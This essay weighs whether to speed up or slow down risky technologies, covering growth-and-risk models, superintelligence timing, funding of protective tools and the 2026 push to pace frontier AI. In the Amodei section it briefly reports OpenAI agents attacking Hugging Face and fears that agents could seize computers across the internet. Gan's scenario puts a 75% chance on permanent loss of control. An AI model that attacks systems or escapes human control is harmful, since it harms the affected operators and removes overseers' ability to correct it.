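Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right. One of his reasons is that the people who worried most about AI also gave higher chances of catastrophe from asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. Another is that when futurists and biosecurity specialists forecast biological attacks for 2013–2022, their median estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but only one happened. Neither reason is strong evidence about extinction, and Clancy acknowledges this about the second.

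He puts the chance that the experts are right at 25%. If they are, he sees a 50% chance that the danger still depends on new science, and a 50% chance that faster science can't reduce it. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He concludes that funders should usually pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

I​t would be a mistake to read the 6% as reassuring on its own.

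Six per cent of the experts' figure is still an annual extinction risk of about 0.0014%, nine times the superforecasters' estimate. By Clancy's numbers, though, there is an equal chance that the experts are right and faster science reduces the danger, which could offset that risk. He accepts that the bad cases might dominate the calculation, but he declines to do it because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

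Clancy's estimates also show why the attackers-and-defenders ratio isn't enough. In his main model, faster science brings the time of perils forward but doesn't end it any sooner. Each year there is about a 2% chance that something else, such as AI transforming society, ends it. It therefore lasts 50 years on average, and starting it a year early makes it about 2% longer. To compensate, the extra year of science would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2%. Clancy guesses that it would cut the risk by 0.26%, based on how quickly science has reduced ordinary deaths.

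The answer changes if science can also end the danger. The experts' forecasts imply that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity rises from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.41% by mid-century, then falls to 0.13%. If faster science brings forward both the rise and the fall, people spend less time at the higher risk.

### Getting through the dangerous period sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a general theory on this idea. In their simplest model, the annual risk of an existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and technology keeps advancing. Faster progress means less time at each level, so it lowers the total risk if the world eventually becomes safe. If the world never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is eventually certain, so faster progress can't make it more likely.

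Stopping is the worst choice in this model. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival halves about every 700 years. But people might use a long pause to learn to live with the technologies they already had. Risk would then depend on time as well as technology, and the simple model would no longer apply.

#### Why a richer world might be safer

The simple model gives no reason to expect safety to arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. The annual risk is

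δ × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and δ is a constant. New technology always adds danger if *x* stays the same. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all further growth on safety can bring the risk down. They also assume that β is greater than 1, which means that safety spending has diminishing returns.

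At first people are poor and the planner spends nothing on safety, so risk rises. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

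Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if an extra dollar becomes worth less than half as much when consumption doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports this condition.

In their illustration, the dangerous period begins in 1949, and the annual risk is now about 0.1% and starts to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of survival from today is about 65%. A sudden jump of ten years' progress would let humanity skip ten years of risk, raising that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these values to make the curve clear, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

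#### What breaks the result

The conclusion holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology multiplies the danger while safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. If technology grows slowly enough, the yearly risks add up to a finite total and humanity may survive, but if it grows faster, they add up without limit and a catastrophe is certain. Treaties and trusted institutions may well be safety measures of this kind, because faster research doesn't necessarily speed up negotiations.

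The conclusion can also fail if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from having made them. Suppose the annual risk from new experiments is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the annual risk but halves the time needed to make the same discoveries, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the annual risk quadruples and the total risk doubles.

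The next table combines this second case with ordinary state risk. Its figures are invented and show percentage points of risk over a fixed amount of progress.

| Speed of progress | State risk | Risk from new experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Present speed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Twice the present speed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Four times | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Eight times | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

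In this example, the safest speed is twice the present one. If the two starting figures were swapped, it would be half. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy, at least where some state risk exists, but it doesn't show that the world is moving too slowly now.

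Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that faster growth raises the risk from experiments if that risk grows more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. A business blog post, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), reproduces this warning but goes too far in taking the 2025 version to mean that leaders should outrun risk instead of waiting.

A good planner can reduce the problem in the 2024 model by spending more on safety, which a faster pace of experiments justifies. How much this helps depends on the safety measure. One sewage-monitoring system can check for accidents from many laboratories, while every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

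Real governments may not behave like the planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, in some of its scenarios, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even small extinction risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They consider this a great underestimate of the total effort, since it leaves out regulation and work with other aims, but it is still far less than such a planner would spend. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion. In an earlier solo version of their paper, Aschenbrenner warned that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy adds a lot of risk and research yields less and less.

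I find the argument persuasive against stopping all progress indefinitely, and much weaker as a case for speeding everything up.

 The same models favour a more selective approach, since bringing forward only the safety measures would shorten the dangerous period without adding new experiments.

### Early superintelligence as protection

Superintelligence might end many state risks at once. In 2002, Bostrom recommended developing it early, hoping that it would help protect people from other dangerous inventions. McAleese argues that superintelligence is itself a step risk but, if aligned, could prevent most later catastrophes. Delaying it would leave humanity to face other risky steps, such as advanced nanotechnology, without its help.

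The order in which technologies arrive can therefore matter even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk and superintelligence a 20% risk, and that an aligned superintelligence would make nanotechnology safe. The total risk is 20% if superintelligence comes first, but 28% if nanotechnology does, because humanity then has to survive both.

This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers could use the delay to reduce its risk from 20% to below about 11%, letting nanotechnology come first would be safer. A misaligned superintelligence would also provide no protection. Less powerful AI might provide some of the same defences, such as faster vaccine design, with a smaller advance in AI.

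By 2014 Bostrom was much less in favour of faster progress. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, he thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk of AI, and so considered faster progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. The guide also includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. If civilisations usually destroy themselves before they build advanced AI, waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom thought. But the filter might equally lie in the distant past, for example if life hardly ever begins, in which case it would not be evidence about the risk of waiting.

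People alive today have another reason to favour faster progress, because advanced technology might save them from dying of old age or disease, though saving them wouldn't lower catastrophic risk.

#### What would a delay be worth?

Gan tries to quantify the effects of waiting, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the risk near 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year.

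To stay under that limit, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about three months, and the whole reduction roughly 17 months. The company has 30 months: 18 of development plus a year's delay. To finish in time, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and somewhat more in practice, because the company also needs computing power to develop the AI.

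Gan's solution is for the company to do safety research first and then follow its original development path. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can spend much of the rest on safety. If safety research is about 70% as productive as assumed, this policy cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%.

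These figures are based on the forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If it barely does, the delay mainly adds state risk. Gan's model therefore supports a delay only for a developer that will use it for productive safety research.

### When one technology brings another

Choosing the order in which technologies arrive is harder when work on one tends to produce another, which Bostrom calls technology coupling. His main example in *Superintelligence* is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain and running a copy of it on a computer.

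Brain emulation has some appeal as a route to machine intelligence. It needs very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough, and an accurate copy would keep the original person's beliefs and motives, including any compassion. However, Bostrom expects researchers to produce crude copies with distorted minds before accurate ones. He thinks that even before then, their discoveries would probably help others build neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's principles without copying a particular person's brain. He considers this the least safe kind of machine intelligence because it could be messier than AI designed from scratch and still lack human feelings.

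Suppose ordinary AI carries a 25% risk of catastrophe and neuromorphic AI 40%, while accurate emulations carry a 5% risk and then lower the risk from later AI to 15%, for a total of about 19%. If funding emulation research leads to either accurate emulations or neuromorphic AI, it is safer than not funding it only if accurate emulations come first more than 72% of the time. At 50%, funding raises the total risk from 25% to about 30%, even though accurate emulations, which the funder wanted, are the safest of the three technologies.

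One objection is that the coupling between brain emulation and neuromorphic AI may be weaker for some parts of the research than for others. Accurate emulation probably requires probes that can record what happens inside individual brain cells, while neuromorphic AI may need only a rough understanding of how the brain learns. A funder could therefore pay for probes but not for work on general theories of learning. This would help only if data from the probes didn't also lead researchers to those theories.

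Another objection is that emulations might build more powerful AI anyway, so humanity would face two risky transitions instead of one. Supporters reply that emulations could think faster than people and might handle the later transition better. In the example, this benefit lowers the later risk from 25% to 15%. Without it, the total risk with accurate emulation would be about 29%, and there would be no reason to prefer emulation even if it were certain to come first.

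Developers have also built highly capable AI by training networks on vast amounts of data, without scanning brains, so emulation research may add less to AI than Bostrom feared. But if advanced AI is likely to arrive first whatever emulation researchers do, their work is also less likely to make the transition safer.

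## Can the order in which technologies arrive be changed?

Knowing the safest order for technologies to arrive in is useful only if someone can bring that order about. Funding a protective technology lowers risk only if people get to use it sooner than they otherwise would. Governments have both sped up and delayed the arrival of technologies, although it is rarely clear by how much.

### Solar power

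The usual examples of deliberate acceleration are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme. Sandberg thinks each probably sped up its technology by at least a decade. But he considers them poor models, because both were part of an arms race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more peaceful example. Its supporters wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because these would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. They kept working on it even while it was too expensive to compete.

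The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total volume ever shipped has doubled. Halving the price therefore takes just over three doublings, or about 8.6 times the volume. If the total grows by 30% a year, the price falls by about 8% a year. The prices of many manufactured goods fall in a similar way, because workers gain experience and companies standardise their designs.

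If the curve holds regardless of who buys, early purchases lower the price far more than late ones. A government that buys 1 gigawatt of modules lowers the price by 20% if the world has shipped only 1 gigawatt before then, but by about 0.03% if the world has already shipped 1,000 gigawatts.

The early purchase at first puts the industry about 2.6 years ahead, if the total would otherwise grow by 30% a year. But if nobody else buys more as a result, the lead shrinks to about three months after ten years, because one extra gigawatt is then a small part of the total. The industry keeps more of its lead if the lower price attracts new buyers, whose purchases lower the price further.

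The curve doesn't prove that public support caused the fall in price. Cheaper modules also sell better, so some of the causation runs from price to sales, and Sandberg notes that survivorship bias sometimes contributes to such curves. Still, companies had little reason to pay for decades of research on an uncompetitive product, so public support plausibly brought cheap solar power forward by years. Sandberg expects funding to make the most difference to neglected technologies, and thinks unglamorous work is often a good sign.

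### Operation Warp Speed

The Institute for Progress (IFP) says the American government's Covid vaccine programme produced a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. The government combined financial incentives for manufacturers with simpler regulation and work across many agencies.

The programme probably brought the vaccine forward by months. Drug companies would have hurried in a pandemic anyway, and Russia and China were vaccinating people by the end of 2020 without American money. The seven and a half years that the vaccine would have taken at a tenth of the actual speed is therefore the wrong comparison. Saving months was still extremely valuable when thousands of people were dying every day.

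The case is encouraging for technologies that are nearly ready. It is weaker evidence about protection against a danger that hasn't arrived, because few governments will spend so much or change their rules so quickly before an emergency.

### Permissive action links

Inventing a safety technology early achieves little if its users don't want it. The American armed forces, for example, resented permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. Sandberg adds that even after the locks were installed, somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros, which would have made the locks almost useless.

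Security engineers advise building protection into a system from the start, because protection added late often does little. A funder therefore needs to find out what is holding a technology back. If the locks had been ready five years sooner but the officers' resentment had lasted just as long, the weapons might have been no safer. Spending on winning over the officers, or on designing the locks into the next generation of weapons, could have done more than spending on research.

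### When do bans hold?

The other way to change the order is to delay the hazard. Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can impose a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many regulators, developers or customers have a say.

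Two bans that have largely held:

- **Nuclear weapons.** In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have them by the end of 1964. According to the Institute for Progress, only France and China developed them in those four years, and only four more countries have done so since. Governments couldn't keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict materials and key components. Sandberg gives more credit to political pressure than to law.
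- **Blinding lasers.** A United Nations protocol of 1995 prohibited weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. Few armies seem to want them, although some have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors.

Two that failed:

- **Encryption.** In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption. The controls achieved little, because people could easily copy the code and send it across borders.
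- **Recreational drugs.** Decades of enforcement have not stopped people from making and using them. The bans did drastically reduce scientific research on the drugs, while criminals found new ways to make fentanyl and invented drugs that the law didn't cover.

The drug bans suggest a risk in banning dual-use technologies. Scientists need funding and usually obey the law, so they are easier to stop than criminals. A ban could therefore delay work on defences more than work on attacks.

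None of the bans that Sandberg describes was completely effective, so a ban is poor protection against a weapon that has no feasible defence. But a ban that lasts twenty years is enough if a defence will be ready in fifteen. Temporary restrictions can also have lasting effects. American secrecy orders on patents reduced the number of later inventions that built on the secret ones, even after the government lifted the orders.

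### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse applies to actions that affect everyone even if only one person takes them, such as publishing a secret or releasing a new organism. People with the same good intentions will still judge such an action differently, and the most optimistic may go ahead when the rest would rightly have refused.

The unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when a project is useful, because the project needs only one supporter to go ahead. Harmful projects also need only one, so this helps only funders who have judged the technology correctly.

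The curse also makes delay harder than acceleration. If three laboratories would reach a dangerous capability in 2030, 2031 and 2033, persuading the first to stop would delay it by only one year, and preventing it would require all three to stop. Someone who wanted the capability in 2029 would need to help only one laboratory reach it by then. Speeding up the slowest from 2033 to 2031 would make no difference, because the capability would still arrive in 2030.

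Forethought prefers acceleration partly for this reason. It adds that other investors may step in when one withdraws. For example, after Congress restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 1996, private funders continued to support it, and some states offered their own money to keep researchers from leaving.

Speeding up a technology also provokes less opposition than slowing one down. Forethought points out that people trying to build powerful technologies will resist being slowed down, while almost everyone will accept faster progress on something useful. Sandberg agrees that new funding is easier to win support for than cuts, but expects resistance wherever people think one field's gain is another's loss.

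### Why a head start may not last

Forethought expects strong, lasting accelerations to be rare in AI because companies may move their own money elsewhere when a donor funds an application, later automation may make the work cheap, and new technology may make it obsolete. But companies might take a year or two to adjust, and the application could be useful in the meantime.

Automation limits how much sooner work done today can make a technology arrive. If a task that takes ten specialists a year today will take an AI system an afternoon in three years, the specialists' work brings the technology forward by three years at most. To guard against obsolescence, Forethought prefers good datasets, which developers can use with many kinds of model, over software that improves one particular model.

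A temporary head start can still prevent a catastrophe if it comes at the right time. If funding makes a screening system for dangerous DNA ready in month 18 instead of month 24, the funding adds protection only during those six months.

| Hazard arrives in month | Months of protection the funding adds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 22 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 |

In the first row, the world also spends eight months exposed before the system is ready. In the next two, the funding removes the exposure by getting the system ready before the hazard arrives. In the last, the system would have been ready in time without the funding. A funder who doesn't know when the hazard will arrive has to average over these cases, so a six-month gain is most valuable when the hazard is likely to arrive close to the date the system would be ready.

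Some accelerations also last because they lead to further progress. Solar modules attracted buyers, which led to further improvements, and an AI tool might collect data that makes the next version better. A successful demonstration can also show companies that there is a market, so that they start developing the kind of technology the donor supports.

### Which AI tools would Forethought accelerate?

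Forethought recommends three kinds of tool.

| Purpose | Examples | How they might reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with moral philosophy | People see dangers earlier and make fewer serious mistakes |
| Coordination | Negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy | Rivals find agreements and can check that others keep them |
| Specific risks | Automated AI safety research, information security, detection of new pathogens | Defences keep up with particular dangers |

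It suggests several ways to bring safety-advancing AI applications forward. To speed up a tool that helps people avoid bad decisions, someone could collect examples of past mistakes to train it on. A benchmark for negotiation would give developers a target and a quick way to measure improvement. Supporters could also persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for these applications, or make the tools easier to use, which matters when the AI is already good enough but people still don't trust it.

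Automated treaty verification looks especially promising, because companies have little reason to build it and governments can't rely on many agreements without it. Tools for reasoning are harder to judge, because anyone can use them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities sometimes take fewer precautions than teams that know nothing. So even an accurate forecasting tool might make the race more dangerous, for example by showing a company that its rival is two months behind.

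Forethought thinks that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up safety-advancing tools. It gives good reasons to expect this to work to some extent, but no example of a tool that arrived earlier because of such efforts, so the 30% figure is a judgement about a largely untested strategy.

### How do funders choose?

IFP has tried to turn the strategy into projects that people can fund. In 2025 it published The Launch Sequence, a collection of proposals for things America should build before advanced AI arrives. On 23 January 2026 it invited more proposals for accelerating science, strengthening security, and adapting institutions.

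An applicant starts with a pitch of 200 to 400 words, which must explain why the problem matters, why the market won't solve it fast enough, and what exactly somebody should build. Advanced AI must be an important part of the problem or the solution. IFP helps successful applicants write a plan of up to 2,000 words, which usually takes 8 to 14 weeks, and introduces them to funders. Authors receive $10,000 when IFP publishes the plan, and someone who supplies only the idea can receive $1,000.

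The question about the market is good because it directly addresses whether a project would make a technology arrive sooner than it otherwise would. IFP's published criteria don't cover what attackers could learn from the project or how much it might speed up a hazard. A project could therefore meet every criterion and still raise total risk. IFP may catch such projects when it consults its advisers, but adding a question about spillover would make this more likely.

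IFP also reports what happened to the proposals from 2025.

| Proposal | Area | Result by January 2026, according to IFP |
|---|---|---|
| X-Labs | Science | Inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme and a bill in Congress |
| Biotech's Lost Archive | Science | A new fund to buy companies' drug-approval documents |
| The Replication Engine | Science | A bill in preparation |
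| The Great Refactor | Security | Grants to explore founding a nonprofit |
| Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics | Security | The author is expanding sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory |
| A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Security | The author is working on it at RAND |

This is impressive progress for less than six months, but it consists of money, bills and continuing work, none of which yet shows that a protective technology reached its users sooner. IFP says the last two authors are *continuing* their work, so they might have done much of it anyway. The largest sum went to science in general, which speeds up hazards as well as defences.

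The first plan that followed the 2026 call, the Institute for Progress's Deliverome Project, is also about science. It aims to find ways to deliver precision medicines to the right place in the body. Before supporting it, a funder concerned with catastrophic risk would want to know whether the delivery methods include engineered viruses, because Sandbrink and Koblentz found misuse risks in viral-vector vaccines.

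Much more money may be coming. IFP reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or helping society withstand AI's risks. In 2025 IFP put spending on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year, so the commitment equals about 250 years of spending at that rate. But IFP doesn't say how the foundation will divide the money between the two causes, or how many years it will take to spend it.

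With sums this large, good projects and people to run them could become scarcer than money. An extra donation would then change the arrival dates of few technologies, while someone willing to lead a neglected project might shift one by years. That supports IFP's decision to look for project leaders as well as ideas.

A funder that wants to know whether its grants make technologies arrive sooner should record, before paying, when each technology would probably be in use without the grant. If a technology arrives earlier than forecast, that doesn't prove the grant sped it up, because the forecast might have been wrong. But over dozens of projects, comparing the forecasts with the actual dates would give a better estimate of the acceleration than a list of legislative bills and new organisations.

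### The case for slowing AI

Accelerating safety technologies may not be enough if the hazard is moving too fast. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

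The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask for a pause. The Decoder describes this as asking for the ability to brake, and notes that the signatories disagree among themselves. Their request fits well with differential technological development, because the tools for slowing AI are themselves protective technologies that somebody has to develop in time. IFP's call for proposals already includes one such tool, a way for a company to prove what its computers are running without revealing its models.

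#### Amodei's plan

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet.

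His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order.

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

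Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This is the right kind of argument for delay, since it explains what people would do with the time. But he doesn't estimate how much risk a year of research would remove, and critics such as Bowkis and colleagues doubt that researchers can tell when their results are wrong.

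#### Could a slowdown hold?

The prospects are mixed by Sandberg's criteria. Training the most powerful models requires huge data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. But demand is enormous, and no single authority controls the companies and countries involved. If Buterin is right that laptops will catch up with today's supercomputers, limits on data centres will also become less useful for containing today's capabilities.

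Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which AI companies might all prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by racing, whatever the others do. A company can still gain by racing after outside evaluators confirm that its rival has slowed. But evaluators help rivals notice and respond when someone breaks an agreement to slow down, and a government can't enforce a limit that it has no way to check. Signatories of a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) therefore asked the companies for a jointly negotiated framework that third parties could verify, in addition to action by governments.

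There has been some progress on the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. He also proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely.

Agreement between governments looks much harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The objection has some basis, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while the companies slow down. The two governments have at least agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents,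 which is easier than agreeing on limits but might help them build trust.

Some critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and wants Anthropic to lead so that other companies copy its safety practices. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example also draws others into the race, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances worldwide while keeping current, safe uses of AI. That would allow more time than Amodei's plan if governments agreed to it, but it needs the international cooperation that has been hardest to get.

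### What does delay cost?

Delay also keeps useful technologies from people who need them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP cites global health grant-maker Jacob Trefethen's list of medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year.

If slowing AI held up all of those technologies by one year, about 3.6 million people would die as a result, or 0.044% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.044 percentage points. Someone who expects a reduction of one point would therefore expect the delay to save more than twenty times as many lives as it lost, while someone who expects a reduction of 0.01 points would oppose it.

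Pacing AI would probably do less harm than the 3.6 million figure suggests, because IFP itself blames much of the wait for new drugs on slow trials and approvals. Governments could speed up both while companies slowed the development of more powerful models. But Trefethen's list leaves out the other benefits that better AI might bring, so the harm could also be greater.

In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford worries about delays that outlast their justification. He thinks excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and held back medical treatments. In the 1820s, before any locomotive passenger service existed, one critic of the railways hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford also warns that people who sincerely fear a technology often end up allied with businesses that want to block competitors. Canada banned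 margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry.

That suspicion applies to AI too, because leading companies could benefit from limits that keep rivals from catching up. This is a reason to let outsiders set and check the limits, and to give the limits an end date or a condition for lifting them. The danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

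Crawford considers safety one of the achievements of progress and supports testing technologies before people rely on them. He wants people to identify and solve the risks of AI so that development can continue. He was writing when the best-known AI systems were chatbots and image generators, and his approach works best when solutions can keep pace with the technology. Amodei argues for slowing down because solutions no longer keep pace.
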